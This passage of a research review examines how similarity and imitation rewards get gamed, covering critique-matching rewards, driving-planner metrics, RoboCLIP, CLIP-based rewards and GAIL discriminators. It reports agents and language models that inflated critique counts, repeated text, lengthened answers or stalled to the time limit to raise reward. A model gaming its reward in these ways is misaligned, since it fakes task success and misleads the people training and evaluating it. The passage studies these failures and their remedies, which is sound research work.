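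They therefore added a bonus for critiques that make the same points as a human critique of the same answers. Here the human text serves as the demonstration. Another language model counts the points in both texts and the matches between them, from which it calculates three numbers:

- Recall is the number of matches divided by the number of human points.
- Precision is the number of matches divided by the number of points the model made.
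- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

Suppose the human critique makes four points:

| The model's critique | Points counted | Matches counted | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A focused critique | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A list of everything that might be wrong | 20 | 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| One good point written four times, counted once | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 |
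| The same text, with every copy counted as a match | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Wang and colleagues first used recall as the reward. The model learned to produce too many critiques, as in the second row. The problem became apparent when its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

They switched to F1, which penalises surplus points, and trained for longer. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, which made its responses extremely long. The similarity reward rose implausibly, while the reward for choosing the right answer fell. The paper doesn't explain why repetition raised the similarity reward. The miscount in the last row may be the cause, which would resemble the flaw in dynamic time warping that lets many of an agent's frames match one moment of a demonstration. But these runs also used a second model, trained to predict the reward where no human critique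 was available, and the repetition may instead have made that model predict too high a reward.

The fix instructed the scoring model to check for repetition first and, if it found any, to give zero for recall, precision and F1. The final design also limits the bonus. A wrong choice earns 0 whatever the critique says. A right choice earns 1, plus a fixed bonus of at most 1 if F1 exceeds 0.5, so similarity beyond that threshold earns nothing extra.

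Before training, recall with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the scorer agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 46 of 49 critiques, the best result of any measure they tried. F1 with the same scorer and the same way of counting points agreed on 42. But this test is little evidence of how well a measure works on critiques unlike those in the sample, and training produced critiques of that kind. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem describes this weakness.

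The similarity bonus still seems to have helped. The smaller of the two models averaged 0.616 across seven benchmarks without the bonus. The paper reports an average of 0.648 with it, but the seven scores listed average only 0.634. The accounts of both hacks are brief and contain no measurements, so it is unclear how far the reward rose or how many training runs went wrong.

### Distance from a human driver's path

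A planner for a self-driving car decides where the car should go over the next few seconds. An easy way to evaluate one is to feed it a recorded drive and measure how far its planned path is from the human driver's. This is called open-loop evaluation, because the planner never controls the car and its plans don't affect what happens next.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, tested how much information about the road a planner needs to do well on this measure. They trained a small network, Ego-MLP, that receives no camera images, only the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle, and a driving command such as "turn left". They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two much more elaborate camera-based planners, on nuScenes, a public set of recordings. They also measured how often the planned paths ran into the edge of the road.

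| Planner | Average distance from the human's path | Rate of hitting a road edge |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| VAD with blank camera images | 0.46 m | 3.71% |
| Ego-MLP, which has no cameras | 0.35 m | 2.93% |
| Straight ahead at the current speed | 0.83 m | 8.62% |

The planner without cameras came closest to the human driver. VAD with blank images was as close to the human driver as UniAD with working cameras, although VAD could no longer detect anything around it. One reason is that 73.9% of the recordings show driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually enough.

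The distance score could also rank two planners in the wrong order. When Li and colleagues trained one of their planners to recognise the road layout as well, its rate of hitting road edges fell from 4.26% to 2.60%, but its average distance from the human's path rose from 0.55 to 0.96 m. The hand-written alternatives also had loopholes. An optional step in UniAD that moves the planned path away from other road users lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate of hitting road edges from 1.72% to 7.83%. When the researchers set VAD's speed input to zero, it planned to stay almost still and got a better road-edge score than it did when driving normally.

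*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) let planners drive in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded traffic. The simulator gives one score for closeness to the human driver's path and another for driving, based on collisions, progress, comfort and similar measures. All scores run from 0 to 100. Other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react to the car ahead of them.

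| Planner | Closeness to human | Driving, others replayed | Driving, others react |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open, a small trained network | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM, a set of rules published in 2000 | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, an extension of those rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open resembled the human driver more than any other planner did, but it drove badly. In one example, its small errors built up within half a second and it eventually left the road. In the same situation, IDM chose a different lane from the human, which made it less similar, but it stayed on the road. PDM-Closed has an advantage in this comparison because it picks its path with a formula much like the simulator's driving score. IDM doesn't use that formula, and it still drove better than every trained planner in the test.

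Even the human's own path scored only 80 when other vehicles could react. Dauner and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the simulated steering, which sometimes drifts from the path. The traffic also differed from the traffic the human had faced when choosing that path.

PDM-Hybrid comes closest to gaming the closeness score, which covers eight seconds of a planned path. It keeps the first two seconds of PDM-Closed's plan and uses a trained network to correct the rest towards what a human would do. The simulated steering uses only those first two seconds, so the car drove exactly as before, but closeness doubled from 42 to 84. An early version won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which ranked entries by the average of the three scores. On the researchers' own test set, that average is 76 for PDM-Closed and 90 for PDM-Hybrid. The researchers explain this openly and advise against using closeness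 as the main measure of a planner.

These scores were used for evaluation, not as rewards. The trained planners learned to predict recorded human paths, without trial and error, so the results don't show what reinforcement learning would do with the same scores. Reinforcement learning might avoid some of the problems, because a tracking reward measures the path the agent actually takes, so a car that drifted off the road would lose reward as it drifted. But a car that safely chose another lane would still lose reward, and one that hit something while staying close to the human's path would still do well unless the reward also covered collisions.

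### How common such failures are

A single case can prove that a failure is possible but not how often it happens, because people tend to write up surprising results and leave out uneventful ones. Murphy is unusual in describing all seven games he tried, including the dull ones. He mentions strategic pausing in two of them, *Bubble Bobble* and *Tetris*. We still can't estimate a general rate from this, because he picked the games himself and used one recording of his own play for each.

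## Experiments with image and video similarity rewards

Controlled experiments can provide clearer evidence than case reports. Almost all experiments on image and video similarity rewards use a simulator, which tracks the position of every object and can be used to check whether the agent completed the task.

### A robot that copies one video

RoboCLIP (Sontakke et al., 2023) rewards a simulated robot according to how closely its attempt resembles a single demonstration video. It uses S3D, a network trained on short clips of people doing everyday things, paired with descriptions. None of the clips shows a robot handling objects. The simulator records each attempt as 128 frames. The program keeps 32 of them, the length of S3D's training clips, and crops each to 250 by 250 pixels. S3D turns these frames into one embedding, and the agent's only reward, given at the last step, is the scalar product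 of this embedding and the demonstration's.

A written description can replace the demonstration video because S3D embeds text and video in the same space. The policy takes the exact state of the simulator as input, and only the reward depends on the camera images.

The clearest successes came in Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen with a robot arm. Agents trained on the similarity reward learned all three tasks, which involved a kettle, a sliding cabinet and a hinged cabinet, from one demonstration each. Sontakke and colleagues measured success by how close the object got to its goal position, so moving an empty gripper would not have counted. Agents trained with two discriminator methods, Ho and Ermon's and a later related one, mostly never touched the objects, even though they received the exact states of the demonstration instead of a video.

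The agents also copied the demonstrator's mannerisms. In the demonstration for the sliding cabinet, the arm swings in a wide arc. The agent swung the same way, missed the cabinet, adjusted, and caught the handle. In the demonstration for the hinged cabinet, the arm twirls its wrist. The agent did the same, missed the handle, and opened the door by pushing near the hinge.

The doors did open, so this is success in an odd style rather than gaming. But it is unclear what the reward measured. Sontakke and colleagues suggest that S3D can register movement even in a visually unfamiliar kitchen. If so, the agent may have earned most of its reward for the swing, and the door may have opened because a swing that close to a door tends to move it. One way to check would be to lock the cabinet and score a video of the same swing.

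Results were weaker on harder tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. On these tasks, the reward came from a text description or from a video of a different setting, such as an animated hand. The arm sometimes approached the right object but didn't finish the task. After further training on one robot demonstration, it completed the tasks it had left unfinished. The unfinished attempts look like gaming, but the published account doesn't show whether they earned about as much similarity reward as finished ones.

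Two variations made the reward worse. In one, several demonstrations replaced the single one. The scalar product then compares the agent with a blend of their embeddings, and the blend may not correspond to any successful attempt. Suppose one demonstration opens a cabinet from the left, with embedding (1, 0), and another from the right, with (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5). A perfect copy of either demonstration scores 0.5, but an arm that hovers in the middle, with an embedding of (0.71, 0.71), scores 0.71. (These numbers are invented.)

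The other variation used CLIP, a network that embeds single images and text, to compare the last image of the attempt with a description of the task. Agents trained this way performed very poorly. Sontakke and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a single image doesn't show movement. However, the test also replaced the demonstration with text, and S3D with a network trained on different data, so any of these changes could be responsible.

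The successes could also hide gaming that appeared later in training, because the researchers trained the agent for a fixed number of steps and then chose its best version by true reward. If success had risen to 60% halfway through and fallen to 10% by the end while the similarity reward kept climbing, the chosen version would still have had a 60% success rate. The researchers list this selection method as a limitation, but for a different reason. A real robot has no true reward to consult, so a person would have to monitor its progress.

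### What happened to RoboCLIP

Researchers now use RoboCLIP mainly as a baseline. For example, *MVR* (2026) rebuilt it with ViCLIP, a newer video network, and used text descriptions instead of demonstrations.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* kept the original network and the demonstration videos, and found that scalar-product rewards for successful videos of the same Meta-World task differed by up to a factor of a thousand. The lack of an upper limit on scalar products is therefore a problem in practice as well as in theory. To address it, the paper scored many 32-frame excerpts from three demonstrations, mapped the 5th percentile of those scores to 0 and the 95th to 1, and clipped anything outside that range. This restores an upper limit, but all videos that score above the 95th percentile now receive the same reward.

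Two other comparisons tested only the text version of RoboCLIP, so they don't show how well a video demonstration would have worked. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that it did poorly on all three Meta-World tasks tested. *Learning Manipulation Skills through Robot Chain-of-Thought with Sparse Failure Guidance* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found it promising only on the simplest of ten tasks. The paper's own method, which splits an instruction such as "open the door" into smaller steps and also penalises resemblance to descriptions of failure, had 5.4 times its average success rate. *RL-VLM-F* may have underestimated RoboCLIP, since *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) repeated part of that comparison and got better results from both RoboCLIP and CLIP.

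One test by Wang and colleagues bears directly on the empty gripper. For every method except RoboCLIP, they made the robot invisible in the Meta-World images so that the networks would focus on the objects. An arm that only copied the right movement would therefore not show up in the images. Rewards based on the cosine between image and text still performed poorly on these tasks, so matching the arm's movement while ignoring the object can't fully explain their failure. The researchers got better results when they asked a large model which of two images was closer to the goal and trained a reward on its answers.

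Most later systems train a model specifically to judge robot videos instead of using a general one. *RoboJev* (2026) lists several, including Video-Language Critic, RoboReward and Robometer, which belong with the progress models.

### High scores for failed attempts

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of false positives in similarity rewards. The researchers compared behaviour with written instructions, not directly with demonstrations. But they tuned the reward models on recordings of expert play, each labelled with the instruction it fulfils, so the rewards still depended on demonstrations.

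They used three environments in which the game itself gives little or no reward until late:

- *Montezuma's Revenge* is an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure while avoiding enemies and falls. The researchers wrote 97 instructions for it, such as "climb down the middle ladder".
- Minigrid is a set of simple worlds made of coloured shapes. The task was to visit several objects in the right order.
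- Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game similar to *Minecraft*. The instructions led towards mining a diamond.

The agent worked through the instructions one at a time. At each step it earned the cosine between the embeddings of its recent behaviour and the current instruction, plus any reward from the game. Once it had collected 2.0 for an instruction, the program moved on to the next. This rule is easy to exploit, because if an irrelevant movement has a cosine of 0.5 with the instruction, the agent can move on by repeating that movement for four steps.

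Before training any agents, Huang and colleagues checked whether the networks could recognise failure. They took recordings that matched their instructions and spoiled them in several ways:

| Change | What a good reward should notice |
|---|---|
| Play the recording backwards | The action is undone |
| Put "do not" in front of the instruction | The recording shows what the instruction forbids |
| Join two recordings in the wrong order | The second task comes before the first |
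| Cut off the second of two recordings | Half of the work is missing |

The spoiled pairs should all have scored low, but they still scored high. The negated instructions matter least for gaming, because an agent can't rewrite its instructions. But it can do things in the wrong order or stop halfway, and the networks gave high scores for both, even though the researchers had included similar spoiled pairs in the tuning data as examples of mismatches.

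During training in *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents collected rewards across large parts of the map, even for falling off cliffs. They tended to repeat easy movements that earned rewards, such as walking in one direction, instead of attempting the jumps that need good timing. In Minigrid, the networks gave undeserved rewards and also often failed to reward agents that had reached the goal. Huang and colleagues suspect that Minigrid's abstract shapes were too different from the images the networks had learned from.

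They measured progress with a score that combines the success rates on individual subtasks and doesn't depend on the similarity reward. They tested one network that uses only the latest frame and another that uses a stretch of recent play. They also tested a novelty bonus, which rewards the agent for encountering anything new.

| What the agent earned | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
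|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Game reward and novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Game reward and similarity, latest frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Game reward and similarity, recent play | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Agents did no better with the similarity reward than without it, and in Minigrid and Crafter they did much worse. The Crafter result is the least convincing of the three because the instructions themselves caused problems. They prescribed a fixed sequence and didn't cover, for example, what to do when a zombie attacks. Rewarding agents for following them might have lowered the score even if the reward had measured perfectly whether they did.

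Huang and colleagues call the behaviour in *Montezuma's Revenge* reward hacking. It fits the definition of gaming in that agents earned reward for things that didn't advance the task. But the maps only show where agents collected reward, so we can't tell from them whether a failed attempt earned as much in total as a successful one would have. An agent may have settled for a small, reliable reward because it never found the larger one.

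Ordinary accuracy tests gave little warning of the problem. On held-out recordings from Crafter, 98% of the pairs that passed the reward threshold were true matches. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the figure was between 83% and 88%. (Some other figures in the same table are inconsistent, so these may not be exact.) Huang and colleagues attribute the tests' failure to the difference between the test recordings and what agents do in training. Expert players rarely jump off cliffs, so a test built from expert play reveals little about how a network will respond to a fall.

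### False rewards compared with missed ones

A noisy reward function can reward failures or leave successes unrewarded. To find out which error does more harm, Huang and colleagues built artificial rewards from the game's internal data and added errors on purpose. One version removed the reward from x% of the states that deserved it. The other kept every deserved reward but added a one-time bonus of 0.1 at locations covering x% of the map. The false bonuses lowered the final score more than the missing rewards did.

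The comparison isn't quite even, because x% of a map contains many more places than x% of a short list of subgoals. A second experiment, in the first three rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, avoids this problem by comparing false rewards with no instruction reward at all. Every agent in the table received a novelty bonus:

| Added reward | Attempts that reached the exit |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Exact reward for each instruction | 100% |
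| Small rewards near each target as well | 73.3% |
| Rewards for instructions in any order | 16.7% |

Agents visited dead ends more often when they received small rewards for being near a target, and they would have done better without those rewards. A falling player can pass close enough to a target to collect a reward, so falling appeared worthwhile.

Exact rewards can also hold an agent back, even when they contain no mistakes, because they are based on an expert's route. Agents with only the novelty bonus found a shortcut, a direct jump to a rope, while the instructions led down a ladder and across a conveyor belt. Agents that followed the exact instructions without the novelty bonus learned more slowly than agents that had only the bonus.

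Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why false rewards do more harm. They treat the similarity reward as a forecast of how much reward the agent can still earn. If the forecast never exceeds what the best policy could achieve, an earlier theorem limits how far it can mislead the agent. A single overestimate breaks this condition. The error can also compound, because an agent drawn to overvalued states will visit more of them. But losing this limit doesn't prove that learning will be slower, so the experiments are the stronger evidence.

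Their remedy is to pay less often. The program first collects similarity scores from pairs known to match and sets a threshold that 90% of them pass. When the agent's score reaches the threshold, it receives a single payment and moves on to the next instruction. A second adjustment lowers the payment for instructions that seem to succeed all the time:

r = max(1[s ≥ q] − f, 0)

Here s is the similarity, q is the threshold, and 1[s ≥ q] is 1 if s reaches q and 0 otherwise. The last term, f, is the share of steps in the previous round of training at which the similarity for this instruction reached the threshold. If the similarity for ladder climbing reached the threshold in 60% of steps, the reward for climbing the ladder falls to 0.4, and if it did so in 2% of steps, the reward is 0.98.

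The threshold controls errors in only one direction. Because it comes from true matches alone, it determines how many successes pass but not how many failures do. The scores nevertheless improved in two of the three environments:

| Similarity reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest frame, original | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Latest frame, new reward | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
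| Latest frame, new reward and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| Recent play, original | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Recent play, new reward | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| Recent play, new reward and novelty bonus | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

The new reward helped most in combination with the novelty bonus. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the combination scored well above the bonus alone, which reached 0.174, and agents now received very little reward for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid, the bonus alone already reached 55.5, and the similarity reward added almost nothing. Crafter scores fell because players have to drink and eat repeatedly to survive, and the adjustment for frequency penalises this repetition. One-time rewards without the adjustment raised the Crafter scores slightly, to 10.7 and 11.1, still far below the 16.8 that agents reached on the game reward alone.

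### Losing the order of events

The reward that ignored order had the lowest success rate in the three-room experiment, 16.7%. Agents kept pursuing the reward for the last instruction, which was to walk left to the door, without first fetching the key they needed to open it. The best policy under this reward was still the right one, because an agent that completed every step would have earned the most in total, so this was more a failure to find that policy in training than gaming in the strict sense.

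The reward in that experiment used coordinates from the game, not similarity. Huey and colleagues ran the corresponding test with video similarity in their paper on ORCA. They explain theoretically why matching frame by frame can reward an agent that reaches the right frames in the wrong order or skips some of them. They trained agents on demonstrations that ran at a different pace from the agent. In Meta-World, the best frame-by-frame method reached an average normalised return of 0.11, and ORCA reached 0.50. For a simulated humanoid, the averages were 6.55 and 43.3, respectively.

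These gains support the claim that order and coverage matter when the timing differs. They don't show how often the older rewards led to gaming, because an agent that pushes a drawer shut again for full reward and an agent that never learns to reach the drawer both have low returns.

### Slow learning or gaming

The same ambiguity arises in *SRPO*, where Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of measuring similarity. They trained a robot policy that takes a camera image and a written instruction. In each round, the robot made a batch of attempts, and the simulator labelled each one a success or a failure. Successes received a reward of 1, and failures received between 0 and 1, depending on how close their embeddings were to those of the successes. The references were therefore the robot's own successful attempts, not recordings of an expert.

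The first version measured closeness using raw pixels, the second using embeddings from ImageBind, a general-purpose network, and the third using embeddings from V-JEPA 2, a world model that learns from video to predict how a scene will develop. Before training, Fei and colleagues tested the measures on 700 successful and 300 failed recordings. They selected successes that moved steadily towards the goal, so a good measure should rise from frame to frame in these recordings.

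| Measure | Correlation with frame number, successes only | Gap between successes and failures, standardised |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.125 | 2.1 |
| ImageBind | 0.957 | 18.1 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.998 | 188.8 |

The pixel version learned very slowly. The ImageBind version improved faster but levelled off at about 85% success, while the world-model version kept improving. In the main experiments, the full method raised average success on a standard set of tasks from 48.9% to 99.2%.

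ImageBind's high correlation of 0.957 didn't prevent the plateau. The tests on recordings also gave conflicting results. On another of the paper's measures of how well successes and failures separate, pixels scored higher than ImageBind (0.548 to 0.408), although agents learned more slowly from pixels.

None of this demonstrates gaming. A failed attempt always earns less than 1 and a success always earns 1, so no failure can match a success, however misleading the embedding is. Poor similarity can only rank the failures wrongly. That can still be costly, because this kind of training compares each attempt with the rest of its batch. Specifically, it subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Here is an invented batch from the cup task:

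| Attempt | Reward with similarity | Training signal | Reward for success only | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on shelf | 1 | +1.11 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Empty gripper copies the movement | 0.9 | +0.88 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Arm stalls | 0.1 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Arm stalls | 0.1 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |

With the similarity reward, training encourages the empty gripper almost as strongly as success, whereas a reward for success only discourages it. An agent could therefore spend a long time on nearly worthless behaviour, which would look like slow learning or a plateau. Fei and colleagues blame the plateau on poor estimates of progress, which would fit this pattern. Confirming it would require watching the remaining 15% of attempts to see whether they resemble successes or just fail.

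This design also relies on the simulator to report which attempts succeeded. RoboCLIP and similar methods were developed largely because such information is often unavailable.

### An experiment without reward hacking

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, reached a more optimistic result. They trained agents only on a reward from CLIP and logged the true reward separately. The agents had to find, lift or move objects in a simulated home, or open the right app on an emulated Android phone. The goals were text descriptions, so this study, like the instruction experiments, is indirect evidence about matching demonstrations.

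Their reward doesn't use the raw cosine. It compares the current image with the desired goal and with a set of other goals, and calculates

p = exp(c_goal / τ) / Σ exp(c_l / τ)

where c_l is the cosine between the image and goal l, the sum runs over all the goals, and τ controls how much small differences count. If p exceeds a threshold, the agent receives 1 and the attempt ends. Otherwise it receives 0.

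If the cosine is 0.30 for the calculator and 0.25 for each of two other apps, and τ is 0.02, then p is 0.86. If a brighter screen raised all three cosines by the same amount, p wouldn't change, so the agent can't gain by making the image resemble everything a little more. But cosines of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15 also give 0.86, so an image that matches none of the goals well can still pass.

The CLIP reward and the true reward rose together during training. Larger versions of CLIP were more accurate at evaluating recorded behaviour and produced better agents. Goals worded as descriptions of a screenshot worked better than goals worded as commands to open an app. A gap between the two rewards persisted, which Baumli and colleagues attribute to CLIP's errors. But within the training budget they did not observe reward hacking, by which they mean the true reward falling while the CLIP reward continues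 to rise.

That definition is narrower than the one used here. If the agent receives the reward in 80% of attempts and reaches the goal in 60%, at least a quarter of the rewarded attempts are failures, even if neither curve falls. However, the size of the gap in their experiments doesn't directly measure gaming. Their graphs compare the CLIP reward on training goals with the true reward on goals held back for evaluation, and an agent may do worse on the evaluation goals because they are new.

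The design also leaves less to exploit than the one in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Each attempt gives a total reward of at most 1 and ends as soon as the agent is rewarded, so the agent can't accumulate small rewards by repeating an easy movement. Once p is over the threshold, a closer resemblance doesn't increase the reward. Huang and colleagues later took a similar approach with their single rewards, and their scores in *Montezuma's Revenge* and Minigrid improved. The two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the absence of hacking to the reward rule alone.

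The strength of this result then depends on the training budget, which the main text does not give. An agent can only exploit a trick after finding it by chance. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 per attempt, the agent has a 61% chance of never finding the trick in 5,000 attempts, but less than a 1% chance of never finding it in 50,000. (These numbers are invented, and a real agent's chances change as it learns.) While the agent is still getting better at the task, its improvement also raises both the true reward and the CLIP reward, which can hide an increase in false rewards. The most informative part of a run would therefore come after the true reward has levelled off, when further training can raise the CLIP reward mainly by exploiting CLIP's mistakes.

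## Experiments with classifiers trained to recognise the demonstrator

A fixed network such as CLIP makes the same mistakes throughout training, so an agent that finds one can exploit it until training ends. Ho and Ermon's method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), uses a discriminator that keeps learning from the agent's behaviour. This seems to close some loopholes, but the reward can still favour long or short attempts regardless of what the agent achieves, and the discriminator can learn to recognise the demonstrator by details unrelated to the task.

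### How retraining can close a loophole

GAIL alternates between retraining the discriminator on the agent's latest attempts and training the agent to raise D, the discriminator's estimate of how likely each moment is to come from a demonstration.

(Ho and Ermon originally gave high values to the agent's behaviour and low values to the demonstrator's. Most modern programs do the opposite, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out, and so do the formulas here.)

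If the discriminator sees equal amounts of both kinds of behaviour and learns perfectly, it gives

D = p_E / (p_E + p_A)

where p_E is how often the demonstrator is in a given situation and p_A is how often the agent is.

Suppose a camera shows the cup, and an empty gripper moving towards the shelf makes up 0.1% of both the demonstrations and the agent's early behaviour (the percentages in this example are invented). D is then 0.5, and the reward −log(1 − D) is 0.69. If the agent comes to spend half its time moving the empty gripper towards the shelf, D and the reward both fall to 0.002. If the cup is on the shelf in 20% of the demonstrations but only 1% of the agent's behaviour, D is 0.95 there and the reward is 3.04. A fixed similarity score would give the same reward for the empty gripper however often the agent moved it.

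In the ideal case, the loop ends when the agent takes each action in each state as often as the demonstrator does. Ho and Ermon note that real demonstrations are too few for this. Most combinations of state and action never appear in them, and an agent that matched them exactly could never try those combinations.

### What happens without retraining

The clearest tests of retraining come from language models. The demonstrations in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) were answers that GPT-5.1 had written for adults or children. The discriminator receives eight numbers about each answer, not the text itself. These include the answer's length, its mix of topics, and another model's ratings of how helpful and harmless it is.

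They first trained a small model to reproduce the demonstrations, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. They froze the discriminator after its initial training in one run and kept retraining it in the other. A third language model judged whether the resulting answers were better than those of the original small model.

| | Frozen discriminator | Retrained discriminator |
|---|---|---|
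| Average answer length late in training | 1,480 tokens | about 648 tokens |
| Chance that a demonstration outscores the agent's answer | 7.6% | about 54% |
| Wins against the original model, ties excluded | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The frozen discriminator had learned to rate longer answers as more likely to be demonstrations, so the agent made its answers longer and longer. In the end, the discriminator scored them above real demonstrations about 92% of the time. The reward went up, but quality fell from its level before reinforcement learning, when the model won 79.0% of its comparisons. Retraining the discriminator prevented this gaming.

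Removing length from the discriminator's input worked almost as well. Without it, the win rate was 83.7% with the frozen discriminator and 84.6% with the retrained one. But this fix requires designers to know which property the agent will exploit. The results also come from a single judge, which may be biased towards certain styles or lengths, and the error margins don't cover variation between training runs.

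Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, saw much the same thing with GPT-5-Chat as the demonstrator. After about 300 training steps with a frozen discriminator, their model produced answers of up to 1,300 tokens. They saw no sign of reward hacking with a retrained discriminator. However, the saved version of each model that they chose to evaluate had to give answers of acceptable length, so the benchmark scores wouldn't reveal a later drift.

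### Rewards that depend on how long an attempt lasts

Retraining the classifier changes its output, D, but not the formula that converts D into a reward. The usual formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so every additional step adds to the total reward. Another common formula, log D, is never positive, so every additional step reduces it. A third, log D − log(1 − D), is positive when D is above 0.5 and negative when it is below.

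Here are the undiscounted totals for four invented attempts, assuming that the agent receives nothing once an attempt is over:

| Attempt | Steps | D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the task as the expert does | 50 | 0.5 | 35 | −35 | 0 |
| Finishes the task clumsily | 50 | 0.3 | 18 | −60 | −42 |
| Stalls until the time limit | 1,000 | 0.3 | 357 | −1,204 | −847 |
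| Fails in a way that ends the attempt | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | −23 | −22 |

With −log(1 − D), stalling earns 0.36 per step and, in total, ten times as much as finishing the task. With log D, failing quickly scores higher than even an expert performance. With the third formula, the expert scores highest, but a clumsy agent still scores higher by failing quickly than by finishing.

Discounting reduces the advantage of stalling but may not remove it. If γ is 0.99, stalling gives a return of 35.7, compared with 27.4 for finishing. Retraining could also help by lowering D for the stalling agent. Without discounting, though, D would have to fall below 0.034 for finishing to give the higher return, which is unlikely if the agent stalls in places the demonstrator also visits.

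*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example in which a detour receives more reward than the expert's route, even with a perfectly retrained discriminator. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of both the expert's and the agent's behaviour, so the discriminator's output, D, is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. The final step is half of the expert's behaviour but a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The step back receives no reward because the expert never takes it. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the expert's route receives 1.78 in total and the detour receives 2.44, because the agent is rewarded twice for the same correct step.

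The bias can also make a method look better than it is. In Hopper, a standard test, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward, and the attempt ends if it falls. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on this task with an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5. The resulting constant reward for each step was enough to teach the robot to stay upright without any demonstrations. The agent scored around 1,000 on the task's true reward, which was about a third of the expert's score but higher than the score from behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's actions.

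The same formula failed completely on two tasks for a simulated Kuka robot arm, which had to reach a particular block quickly or push one block next to another. The agent learned neither task, even from 600 demonstrations that people had recorded in virtual reality.

To correct the bias, Kostrikov and colleagues treat everything after the end of an attempt as one more state, called an absorbing state because the agent never leaves it. The discriminator scores this state like any other, and the agent's return includes the rewards it would collect there forever. In the example above, if D is also 0.5 in the absorbing state and γ is 0.99, finishing the task is worth 69.3, while stalling is still worth about 35.7.

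With this correction, the agent quickly learned both Kuka tasks. But the published pseudocode also uses log D − log(1 − D) instead of −log(1 − D), so the new formula may account for part of the improvement.

An absorbing state doesn't show how an attempt ended. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested this in five small grid worlds. In two of them, an attempt ends early only if the agent succeeds. In the other three, it can also end in failure, when the agent opens the wrong door, opens two doors in the wrong order, or steps into lava. The table gives success rates over 60 attempts, 20 from each of three training runs:

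| Reward | Reach goal | Fetch key, reach goal | Open the red door | Open red, then blue | Avoid lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log D, with D always 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Absorbing-state correction | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

Agents trained on −log(1 − D) ran to the time limit in every world. Jena and colleagues also tried this formula with the discriminator's output, D, fixed at 0.5, and no agent succeeded. That case is plainly gaming, because each step gives a reward of 0.69, so an attempt that runs to the time limit must receive more than a short success. When the discriminator does learn, the low success rates and long attempts suggest the same explanation, but the published results don't include the rewards the agents received.

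With log D as the reward, agents sometimes ended an attempt early without doing the task. The absorbing-state correction did worst on the task with four doors, where only opening the red one counted as success. Jena and colleagues had predicted this, because opening any door leads to the same absorbing state and its rewards. Their own version of the correction learned slowly, so some of its failures may have occurred because the agents hadn't finished learning.

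*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for such methods, includes two that detect this bias. Every step is worth +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so a method biased towards ending early does well only in the second. These tasks are useful because many programs wrongly give the end of an attempt a value of zero, which inflates their scores when the bias suits the task.

### Discriminators that learn irrelevant details

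Żołna and colleagues studied a different failure in simulated robot arms that learned from camera images. They recorded 100 human demonstrations for each task. The simplest task was to lift a red block. They then added two irrelevant blocks to the table.

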